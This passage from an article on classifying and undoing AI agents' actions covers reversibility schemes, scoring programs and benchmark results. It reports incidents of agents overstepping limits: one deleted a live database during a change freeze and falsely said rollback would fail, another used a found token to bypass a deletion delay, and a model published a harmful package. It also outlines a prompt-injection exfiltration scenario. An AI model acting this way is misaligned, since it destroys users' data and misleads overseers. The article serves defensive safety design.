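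| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Completed steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Carry on and take it into account | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict worked about as well as starting again and wasted far less work. But when half or more of the tools were compensable or irreversible, it did no better than carrying on. The tools' classes were assigned in advance, so the test doesn't show how to assign them correctly.

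### Who can restore what

The labels on real tools are cruder. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard whose tool descriptions can include four yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. None of them describes how to undo a change. If a hint is missing, the agent's software should default to the riskier answer. The maintainers' blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), warns that the hints guarantee nothing, since a provider can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway.

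*Can You Undo It?* proposes five classes and a default policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Act |
| R1 | Restoring the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | A known step to an acceptable equivalent, at limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
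| R4 | Impossible | Never act without explicit approval |

R1 has three requirements. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The first two requirements concern reachability, and the third rules out cases like the leaked diagnosis.

The paper's registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers. Of the 203 that change something, it puts 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. For 481 tools, the hints also yield a class, which differs from the registry's class for 118 of them, partly because no combination of hints corresponds to R2.

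One of the paper's authors then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and rated 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 were higher. The sample contained all 31 tools that the registry rated R1, but the reviewer gave that rating to two tools. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outside observers count and who may carry out the recovery. Knowing exactly what a tool does wouldn't settle those differences, because they concern what counts as restored. One reviewer assisted by AI can't establish how much people in general would disagree.

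### Scoring the way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a program look for a way back before each action that would change something. An expert first writes down which tools undo which others, under what conditions and with what loss. The program uses these rules and the current state to assemble a sequence of undo steps, and scores each step between 0 and 1:

- An exact inverse scores *w*, the expert's confidence in the rule.
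- An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds now, and otherwise 0.
- A compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss).
- An action that uses something up for good, or affects an outside system, scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert is 95% confident that a customer can cancel a booking, and sets the loss from the cancellation fee at 0.1. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855, so the agent may book. If the expert sets the loss at 0.2, the score is 0.76 and the program blocks the booking. The result therefore depends partly on the expert's judgment of how bad the fee is. Because only the lowest score counts, fifty bookings that each carry a fee score the same as one.

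Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model, company and method. The average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models. On the retail tasks, it fell for five of the six models, including a drop from 0.46 to 0.21 for gpt-oss-120B.

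The retail results look like the omelette problem. The program most often blocked returns and exchanges, which the rules treat as effects on an outside system but which customers often want. A veto based on reversibility can't distinguish a return the customer asked for from one the agent made by mistake, whereas the default in *Can You Undo It?* is to ask.

The airline gains may not come from searching for ways to undo actions either. In separate runs with one small model, the full program raised the average reward by 0.080, while a version that accepted only exact inverses raised it by 0.087. The airline rules contain no exact inverses, so the second version blocked nearly every change, which apparently helped this model just as much. Reward is also a poor measure of safety, since nobody checked which blocked actions would have done harm.

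### A file, an email and a bank transfer

The table applies the three schemes to the same actions. The last column assumes that the expert wrote sensible rules.

| Action | Zhai and colleagues | *Can You Undo It?* | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file that has a backup | Reversible | R1 if the agent can restore it, R3 if an administrator must | Up to 1 while the backup exists |
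| Email a customer | Compensable | R4 | 0 |
| Make a bank transfer that the sender can still cancel | Compensable | R2 if the cost of cancelling is known | Depends on the loss |
| Make a bank transfer that settles at once | Irreversible | R3 if the bank may recover it, otherwise R4 | 0 |

The example of a deleted file supports the physical view of irreversibility. Whether the file can be recovered depends on the means available, such as a backup and the agent's permission to restore it, not on what anyone wants. An engineer can test this by deleting a file and trying to get it back.

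The email supports Armstrong's view. All three schemes start from the same facts: the message has arrived, the sender can't take it back, and the sender can write again. They differ on whether a correction is good enough. A correction is probably enough for an email that gave the wrong meeting time, but it isn't enough for one that told the wrong person they had lost their job. Both emails are sent with the same tool, so a label on the tool can't distinguish them.

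Whether a transfer counts as reversible depends on the time. A payment that the sender can cancel at nine o'clock may have settled by noon, so the agent needs to know how long it can still be cancelled.

### Real deletions and a published package

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database that held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent, had frozen all changes to the project. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. Lemkin might have believed the agent and given up on recoverable data, which is a good reason to write down recovery options in advance instead of relying on the agent to know them. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback system.

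A second deletion shows how a label can be wrong. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. Someone classifying the action beforehand might have called it reversible because backups existed.

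Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the hosting company, Railway, at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, but then recovered it. So Railway could reverse a deletion that PocketOS couldn't.

Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent bypassed the website. In the company's blog post, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on disk and sent the command straight to Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway (2026) then announced the same 48-hour delay for that interface, so customers can now undo a deletion that an agent sends this way. The delay is what Zhai and colleagues mean by better tools, though it helps only customers who notice the deletion in time.

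Some effects spread too quickly for a delay in deletion to matter. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which one of the company's models published a harmful software package on a public site. The site removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. Removing the package restored the site but not the 15 systems. Publishing therefore fails the third requirement for R1, even though it has an obvious inverse.

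The model had repeatedly said that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic later found that it had disregarded considerable evidence to the contrary. A program outside the model could label actions regardless of what the model believed, but its labels might have been wrong here too. The people running the test thought the environment had no internet connection, so they could reasonably have classed everything in it as having no outside effects.

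Several proposals would give agents better ways to undo their work. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back outside effects, such as emails, until it has checked the whole task. If the check fails, the system releases none of them. Once an email has gone out, the system can only record it or try to compensate for it. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services record which task caused each change, so that they can revert all of a task's effects together. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

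### When undo destroys later work

Even an exact undo can do damage. *Can You Undo It?* describes an experiment in which an agent edits a file and a colleague then edits another paragraph of it. Restoring the saved copy returns the file to exactly its original state, which erases the colleague's work. A merge that compares the versions removes only the agent's edit. If both edits affect the same line, the program leaves the file unchanged and the decision to a person.

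Restoring the old copy fully passes a simple reachability test, because it brings back the starting state. But the colleague would want the file as it would have been if the agent had never touched it, which is the inaction baseline from research on side effects. Recovering that version is harder when several agents are at work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

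Other experiments tested whether the documented undo works. The registry puts saving a set of changes in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, in R1. The standard undo restored the files, but if the agent had been in the middle of merging two versions, the record of the unfinished merge was lost. This result corrects a factual error in the registry. In another experiment, creating and then deleting one kind of database table left an empty internal table behind. The registry puts creating a table in R2 because it is up to the database's owner to decide whether the leftover table matters.

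Whether an action can be undone can depend more on the circumstances than on the tool. When the experimenters closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When the draft was in a rich text editor, it was lost in all three.

### Combinations, unlisted actions and readers

Two actions can be reversible separately but irreversible together. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, and deleting the backup is reversible if the file still exists, but an agent that deletes both loses the contents. Fixed labels don't capture this, but Kang and colleagues' program checks the current state before every action, so it could catch the second deletion if its rules cover the backup.

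Leaks also often involve a combination of capabilities. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol give the example of a tool that searches emails, which becomes dangerous when the agent can also read untrusted web pages and send data out. An attacker can then plant instructions on a web page that make the agent search for private data and send it to the attacker.

*Can You Undo It?* uses a rule that treats any outgoing action as R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. The paper tested the rule on recorded runs from two benchmarks. The rule would have asked for approval before the responsible action in all 29 successful attacks where that action could be identified. A simpler rule that asks before every change would have done so in 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the paper's rule would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule.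 All 11 additional catches depend on treating opening a web page as a possible leak. Nobody knows whether users would have refused when asked.

Actions that nobody listed are harder to deal with. Unknown tools default to R4, which is safe but makes the agent ask about harmless ones too. A listed tool may also cover an unlimited number of actions. For instance, a database command that starts with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call functions that change data. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database didn't use the route with the undo period, so a label on that route wouldn't have stopped it.

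The labels are of little use once someone has read a message. *Can You Undo It?* rates both a birthday greeting to a customer and a leaked medical record as R4, because both tell an outsider something they can't unlearn. It deliberately leaves the severity of the harm to other safeguards. Zhai and colleagues count a correction as compensation, but the recipient may have acted on the first message, forwarded it, or stopped trusting the sender before the correction arrives.
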